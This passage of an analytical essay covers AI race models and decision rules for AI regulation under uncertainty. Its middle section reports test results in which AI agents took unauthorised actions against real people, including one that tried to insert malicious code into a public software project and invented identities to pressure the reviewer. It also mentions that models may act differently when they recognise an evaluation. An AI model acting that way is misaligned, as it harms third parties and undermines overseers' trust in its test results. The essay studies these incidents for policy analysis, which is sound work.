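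The kind of risk used in the experiment is a more serious obstacle. A setback affected only a winner or tied player, and losers kept what they had earned. Suppose the risk is 90 percent and a rival always moves Unsafe. A player who starts Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and expects 16.6 units, while a player who moves Unsafe from the start expects only 6.8. Part of the caution the model predicts at high risk therefore comes from the rule that exempts losers from setbacks. In most race models, a disaster hurts everyone, so falling behind doesn't protect a player.

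Participants also knew the exact risk, whereas real laboratories don't. Fernández Domingos and Han add that real races involve many actors, regulation and reputations, which their design leaves out. They tested only one wording, which labelled the moves Safe and Unsafe, so nobody knows how much the labels influenced people.

The strongest reason to study language models may be that organisations have started to delegate decisions to them. If a laboratory let an AI agent set its release schedule, the agent's behaviour would be the thing to measure, rather than a proxy for it. The experiment would have to use the same language model and instructions as the laboratory's agent, since changing either can completely change the results.

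None of these experiments is fully independent of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on all three, and the experiments share much of their design.

### Counting unauthorised actions

Tests have also begun to provide data on how often AI systems do things that nobody authorised. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such behaviour in July 2026 during an exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code.

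| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. Treating them as independent gives a plausible range for the underlying rate of about 11 to 35 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.5 to 15 percent for Sol, but the real uncertainty is larger.

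The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. OpenAI notes that the agents received no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But in September 2026 AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried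 out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results are compatible because each test gave the models different opportunities. A modeller who wants a single rate of unauthorised action would have to say which opportunities count.

A model may also act differently if it recognises a test, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges for its own results. The measured rate would be too low if the model behaves better when it suspects an evaluation, and too high if it acts recklessly because it thinks the targets are fictional. AISI's evidence on what its agents believed is mixed.

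### From a test rate to a hazard rate

To turn a test rate into the monthly hazard in a race model, an analyst also needs to know how many similar tasks AI systems perform each month outside tests, and how likely an unauthorised action is to end in catastrophe.

Suppose a laboratory's systems perform 1,000 such tasks a month and act without authorisation in 3 percent of them, or 30 times. If each unauthorised action has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the monthly hazard is 0.003 percent. If the chance is one in a thousand, the hazard is about 3 percent. Even an exact test rate would therefore leave the hazard uncertain by a factor of a thousand. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but 19 cases are too few to distinguish between these two possibilities.

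Race models also depend on how the hazard changes when a laboratory slows down or does more safety work. A rate measured for one AI model at one time doesn't show this. The rate may also soon be out of date, because people respond to what they find. After the incident, AISI began to restrict internet access and introduce live monitoring, so the same AI model might cause fewer problems in the next exercise even if its tendencies had not changed.

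### Measurements worth making

Behavioural experiments can't measure the two things that would help most with the backfiring model: firms' costs of safety work and the unregulated safety level. A regulator could measure the unregulated safety level by running the same tests on a sample of products before announcing the law, so that firms have no reason to adjust their results.

For race models, testers could run a fixed set of tasks on successive systems from the same laboratory and record how much time and computing power went into safety work on each. They would need far more runs than AISI had, because reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 3 percent from one of 6 percent takes about 750 independent runs of each system. Testers should also record how far each unauthorised action got and what stopped it, because these near misses are the best available evidence on how often misbehaviour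 leads to harm. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe would still span a wide range, but the tests could show whether faster development goes with more frequent failures.

New experiments could narrow the ranges for the behavioural parameters fairly cheaply. The most useful would be a preregistered test of the exploratory findings on rivals and race position, including a group with no rival. Others could make a setback harm both players, give players only a rough idea of the risk, or let them run several races and see which choices earned the most in other players' races. The last design would let researchers estimate selection strength from actual imitation. Recruiting people who make release decisions at technology companies would help show whether the volunteers were typical of such decision-makers.

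It also matters how one laboratory responds to another's delay, because in Gan's model even the direction of the response depends on the assumed size of the prize. Whenever a laboratory announces a pause, an analyst could record what its rivals do with their release dates and computing power. There would be few cases, however. A shared scare could also slow several laboratories at once, so the analyst would have to separate pauses with a cause specific to one company from those with a common cause.

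## Choosing a policy when the analysis leaves the ranking open

After an analyst has discarded the dominated policies and tested the rest, a regulator may still have several left, each best for some parameter values. The choice then depends on a decision rule, so two advisers who accept the same model and parameter ranges can recommend different policies if they use different rules.

The differences show up in an invented example where the hazard from advanced AI is either low or high, and a regulator can impose no rule, a moderate safety standard or a strict one. The payoffs measure how well society does, counting both the harm and the cost of the rule.

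| Policy | Low hazard | High hazard | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | −10 | −10 | 11 |
| Moderate standard | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Strict standard | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best policy's result at the same level of hazard. If the hazard is low, having no rule is best and yields 10, so the strict standard has a regret of 8. If the hazard is high, the strict standard is best and yields 1, so having no rule has a regret of 11.

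### Four rules

The expected value rule weights each payoff by its probability and picks the policy with the highest total. If $p$ is the probability of high hazard, the expected value is $10 - 20p$ for having no rule, $6 - 6p$ for the moderate standard and $2 - p$ for the strict standard. Having no rule is best if $p$ is below about 0.29, the moderate standard is best between about 0.29 and 0.8, and the strict standard is best above 0.8.

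This rule takes account of every payoff and anything the regulator knows about how likely each one is. The philosopher John Broome recommends it for climate policy even when the probabilities are only best guesses. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of robust decision making, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) identify the main worry about this advice. The policy that looks best under a best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. With a best guess of 0.25, for example, having no rule beats the moderate standard 5 to 4.5. If the right figure were 0.75, having no rule would lose −5 to 1.5.

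Maximin picks the policy with the best worst payoff, here the strict standard. It requires no probabilities and guarantees a minimum payoff, so it appeals to people who think society could not recover from the worst case. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that it is too pessimistic. In the table, it gives up 4 points under low hazard to gain 1 under high hazard. It would still pick the strict standard if the moderate standard earned 600 under low hazard instead of 6.

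Savage proposed minimax regret instead, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the moderate standard, which never falls more than 4 points short of the best choice. Dominitz and Manski find the rule appealing because it limits how far a decision can fall short of the optimum, whichever case turns out to be true. They don't claim it is the one correct rule, since no policy is best in every case and any way of choosing can at most be reasonable.

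Under robust satisficing, a policy is acceptable if it does well enough across a wide range of cases. If the regulator requires a payoff of at least zero, both standards pass and having no rule fails. People who would never agree on an ideal outcome can sometimes agree on a minimum, but they may then need another criterion to choose among the policies that meet it.

### Break-even probabilities

Suppose one legislator puts the probability of high hazard at 35 percent and another puts it at 70 percent. If they choose by expected value, both prefer the moderate standard, because both figures are between 29 and 80 percent. A third legislator, who puts the probability at 10 percent, prefers no rule. The three have to settle only whether the probability is above 29 percent, and evidence too weak to establish an exact figure might be enough for that.

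The break-even probability between two policies depends on what the more cautious one costs if the hazard is low and what it saves if the hazard is high:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost} + \text{saving}}.$$

The break-even probability for the moderate standard compared with no rule is $4/(4+10)$, or about 29 percent. If high hazard without a rule had a payoff of −100 instead of −10, the saving would be 100 and the break-even probability would be less than 4 percent. People who disagree about how bad the worst case is will therefore also disagree about the break-even probability.

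Dominitz and Manski apply a similar calculation to a doctor's choice between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. Suppose a patient who is only monitored scores 1 if healthy and 0 if sick, while treatment always cures the disease but has side effects that reduce the score to 0.9. The doctor should treat if the chance of illness is above 10 percent. If the doctor knows only that the chance is between 4 and 20 percent, choosing treatment could lower the expected score by up to 0.06, while choosing monitoring could lower it by up to 0.1, so treatment is the minimax-regret choice.

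With two options, the rule always depends on whether the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability. The doctor makes the same choice as a Bayesian who thinks the probability is 12 percent, the midpoint. The doctor only has to defend the two ends of the range, though a Bayesian might say that the rule merely conceals a prior.

### A policy that nobody chooses

Another possible policy is a halt to new AI systems, which earns −5 if the hazard is low and 9 if it is high. Adding it does not change the payoffs of the other policies, but it raises their regrets under high hazard, because the best result there is now 9 instead of 1.

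| Policy | Regret if hazard is low | Regret if hazard is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Moderate standard | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Strict standard | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Halt | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Under minimax regret, the regulator now switches from the moderate standard to the strict one because of a halt option that it does not choose.

Some decision theorists consider this irrational. They hold that a winning policy should still win after a losing option is removed, a requirement called Sen's condition α. Here, removing the halt makes the strict standard lose to the moderate one, even though both standards' payoffs stay the same. A lobbyist who wanted the strict standard could therefore get it by proposing a halt, even if nobody would vote for the halt itself.

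Defenders of regret have at least two answers. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the developers of robust decision making want strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the available alternatives. On this view, the halt is relevant even if it isn't chosen, because the regulator could have done much better by choosing it under high hazard. Dominitz and Manski answer more generally that they want decision theory to improve actual decisions and do not value consistency across hypothetical sets of options for its own sake.

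The first answer explains why all the regrets under high hazard increase, but not why the strict standard should overtake the moderate one. Choosing the strict standard over the moderate one still means giving up 4 points in one case to gain 1 in the other. Once the halt is available, the strict standard never has the highest expected value, because the moderate standard is better up to $p = 0.55$ and the halt is better above that. If payoffs added up across the market, a regulator could put 70 percent of it under the moderate standard and halt the rest, earning 2.7 whatever the hazard, which is more than the strict standard earns in either case.

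Minimax regret is therefore easier to defend when the options are fixed, as when a legislature has two bills before it. When advisers can invent new options, they should at least report whether leaving out the extreme ones changes the choice.

### How good is good enough?

Satisficing can have the same problem. Analysts using robust decision making usually define a satisfactory policy as one with small regret. If they accept a regret of up to 8, both standards are satisfactory before anyone proposes the halt, but only the strict one is afterwards. With a fixed requirement, such as a payoff of at least zero, adding the halt doesn't change which of the other policies are satisfactory.

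Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed requirement for this reason, and compare the choice to an election in which each probability distribution that fits the evidence has a vote. Suppose a carbon tax combined with a subsidy ranks first under 60 percent of the distributions, and a tax alone ranks first under the other 40 percent. If each distribution votes only for its top-ranked policy, the combined policy wins. But if somebody proposes two versions of the combined policy with different subsidies, the 60 percent may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40 percent. Letting each distribution vote for every policy that is acceptable under it avoids this, as long as the standard for acceptability doesn't depend on the list of options.

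They also think a fixed requirement suits catastrophes better. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, nobody would have any regret in the technical sense, but it would still be a catastrophe.

The result can depend heavily on the payoff the regulator requires. Suppose the requirement is an expected payoff of at least 1, and we rank policies by the share of values of $p$ between 0 and 1 for which they meet it. The strict standard meets it for every value, the moderate standard for 83 percent of values, and having no rule for 45 percent. If the requirement is 2 instead, the strict standard fails for every value of $p$ above zero, and the moderate standard ranks first, at 67 percent.

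Counting values of $p$ seems to imply a uniform prior, as counting futures does, but Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial defence. If a set of probability distributions only describes how vague the evidence is, none of them is the true one, so measuring the share that favours a policy does not give each one a probability of being true. They concede that this defence fails for counting futures, because exactly one future will occur.

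Satisficing might also permit a regulator to choose a dominated policy, since a policy can be good enough even if another is better in every case. Mogensen and Thorstad respond by treating being good enough as necessary but not sufficient. Even with this change, they are unsure that the rule is right, because some voting methods avoid thresholds and might work better. Robust satisficing also has no long record of success that could settle the question, since most of the decisions it has informed will take decades to play out.

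### Drawing up the table

All four rules need a finished table. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that decision theorists have mostly studied how to choose from such a table, while engineers and policy analysts have paid more attention to how to draw it up.

One of Helgeson's examples is a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts began with a policy of leaving the reservoirs as they were and a requirement of a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any year. They worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall for which the reservoirs would fall short. That left two cases, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", so climate scientists could concentrate on how likely the first was instead of forecasting the region's weather in detail.

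The simplicity has drawbacks. "Too Dry" includes both slight shortfalls and severe droughts, so no single payoff describes it, and the line between the cases would move if the city built another reservoir. "High hazard" in the AI example has the same problems. A regulator who is mainly worried about the very worst outcomes should give them their own column.

But adding columns can change the choice under the expected value rule if analysts weight every column equally. With one column for each level of hazard, the moderate standard wins. If analysts divide high hazard into five types with identical payoffs, the probability of high hazard rises from 1/2 to 5/6 and the strict standard wins. Maximin and minimax regret still give the same answer, because the extra columns don't change any policy's worst payoff or largest regret. So the choice under equal weighting depends on how analysts divide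 up the possibilities, while the choice under minimax regret depends on which policies they list.

A column may also be missing because nobody has thought of it. With minimax regret, the choice can then depend on the degree of membership that Dominitz and Manski would give such a case, and on how much better one policy could be in it. Suppose the regulator is choosing only between the two standards, and the largest regret is 1 for the moderate standard and 4 for the strict one. In an unforeseen case, the strict standard would do at least as well as the moderate one and possibly 10 points better. With a degree of membership of 0.5, that case gives the moderate standard a weighted regret of 5, which is more than 4, so the strict standard becomes the better choice. If the possible advantage were only 6 points, the weighted regret would be 3 and the moderate standard would remain the better choice.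 Put in this form, the precautionary principle, which favours well-understood options over ones that might bring unpleasant surprises, is something people can check and dispute.

### Do the rules disagree in practice?

The rules give different answers on the bill considered earlier, a deployer-only standard of 0.55 in the backfiring model. Safety is 0.55 with the bill and either 0.75 or 0.375 without it, depending on which firm's safety work costs more. Under maximin, the regulator passes the bill because the worst outcome is 0.55 with it and 0.375 without it. Under minimax regret, the regulator rejects it because passing it could lower safety by 0.2, while rejecting it could forgo a gain of only 0.175. A regulator who required safety of at least 0.5 in both cases would pass it.

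Researchers in water and climate planning have faced the same problem. McPhail and colleagues (2018) sort robustness measures into four groups, based on expected value, other features of the distribution such as its spread, regret, and satisficing. Different measures can rank the same policies differently. However, regret-based measures tend to agree with one another, according to a climate study that cites McPhail and colleagues and earlier work on water systems by Herman and colleagues (2015).

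That study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), is an unusually large test of minimax regret. The researchers built 100 climate-economy models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air will be possible, and five damage functions. They calculated the best path of emission cuts for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models. Within each model they averaged over uncertain parameters in the usual Bayesian way, and used regret only to compare results across models.

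The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and then removes more carbon dioxide than the economy emits. About 80 percent of the paths reach net zero later, and 30 percent only after 2100. Under the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, while some other paths reach 5°C in some models.

Rapid cuts do well because emitting too much is a much worse mistake than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes on average four times as much regret as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect that only one of the five damage functions includes. The minimax regret choice therefore depends heavily on this function, and someone who thinks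 it is wrong has good reason to doubt the 2050 date.

### How much of the climate result comes from the rule?

Rennels and colleagues compared their path with one that maximises average welfare across all 100 models, weighted equally. The average-welfare path eliminates emissions nearly thirty years later than theirs, and they attribute the difference to using regret instead of expected value.

They also picked the path with the smallest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. This casts doubt on the explanation, because minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare. In the original AI table with equal weights, the three policies have average payoffs of 0, 3 and 1.5 and average regrets of 5.5, 2.5 and 4. Each policy's two averages add up to 5.5, so the policy with the highest average payoff must have the lowest average regret. The same is true of the climate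 models, because the best achievable welfare in each model doesn't depend on which path the analyst is judging.

If Rennels and colleagues had applied the expected value rule to the same 100 paths, it would therefore have picked one that reaches zero in 2050. The later path came from a separate calculation that could choose any feasible path, including compromises that are not ideal for any single model. The gap of nearly thirty years between that path and the one with the smallest average regret must come from the different sets of paths available to the two calculations, or from numerical error, not from aversion to regret.

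The path with the smallest maximum regret also came from the list of 100. A search over all feasible paths might find one with a smaller maximum regret that reaches zero at a different date. Among the 100 paths, the choice between the two rules makes little difference before 2050 and mainly affects how soon large-scale carbon removal begins. The study is good evidence that rapid cuts protect against the worst models, but much weaker evidence that expected value would recommend waiting.

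Rennels and colleagues did not test satisficing, which they say might change the rankings more. When they repeated the analysis with a higher discount rate, the chosen path remained strict. Every path in the study is fixed in advance, so none allows governments to cut emissions quickly at first and relax later if the damage turns out to be mild.

### Waiting and reversible policies

A regulator who doesn't know whether the hazard is high may want to wait for better evidence. In the AI example with the original three policies, if waiting caused no loss and the evidence were conclusive, the regulator would always choose the best policy, earning 10 if the hazard is low and 1 if it is high. If the two are equally likely, the average is 5.5, compared with 3 for imposing the moderate standard immediately.

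Waiting is not free if something irreversible can happen in the meantime. Suppose that under high hazard there is a chance $q$ that a disaster occurs before the evidence arrives, with a payoff of −10. Waiting is then worth

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-10) = 1 - 11q$$

if the hazard is high. Treating this average as the payoff under high hazard, we can work out how much danger each rule tolerates. The last column assumes a 10 percent chance of disaster in each year of waiting.

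| Rule | Accepts waiting if $q$ is at most | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even odds | 45% | 5.8 years |
| Minimax regret | 36% | 4.3 years |
| Satisficing at zero | 9% | 11 months |
| Maximin | 0% | None |

These limits are generous because they are based on the assumption that the evidence will settle the question. If the research might be inconclusive, waiting is just as dangerous but has a smaller expected benefit, so the regulator should wait less.

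Climate models with tipping points give a similar reason to act early. A study reviewed in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* found that the risk of an irreversible change significantly raised the best carbon price, even with conservative assumptions about how likely and how harmful the event is. A government that waited for clear evidence that an ice sheet was collapsing would get it too late to prevent the collapse.

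A staged policy can reduce the danger while still allowing the regulator to learn. Suppose the regulator imposes the moderate standard during the research, then switches to whichever policy is best. If the temporary standard prevents the disaster and lowers the payoff by 1 point whatever the hazard, this plan yields 9 under low hazard and 0 under high hazard. Its largest regret is 1, so minimax regret ranks it above waiting without a rule if $q$ is above 9 percent. Expected value with even odds does so if $q$ is above 18 percent. The strict standard still ranks first under maximin because it guarantees 1.

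This works only if the regulator revises the standard. If firms that have already paid to comply lobby to keep new competitors out, the temporary standard may become permanent, and the plan does no better than the ordinary moderate standard. A legislature can reduce this risk by giving the standard an expiry date, but then a divided legislature might let it lapse even if researchers find a high hazard.

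Regulators also need to consider which mistakes they can undo. They can repeal a testing requirement, but nobody can recall an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once its developer has published them. Restrictions can also do lasting damage, for example if a laboratory moves abroad or a less careful rival takes the lead while others pause. Nobody has measured $q$ for AI, but as with $p$, advisers can choose between waiting and the temporary standard if they agree on whether $q$ is above the break-even level.
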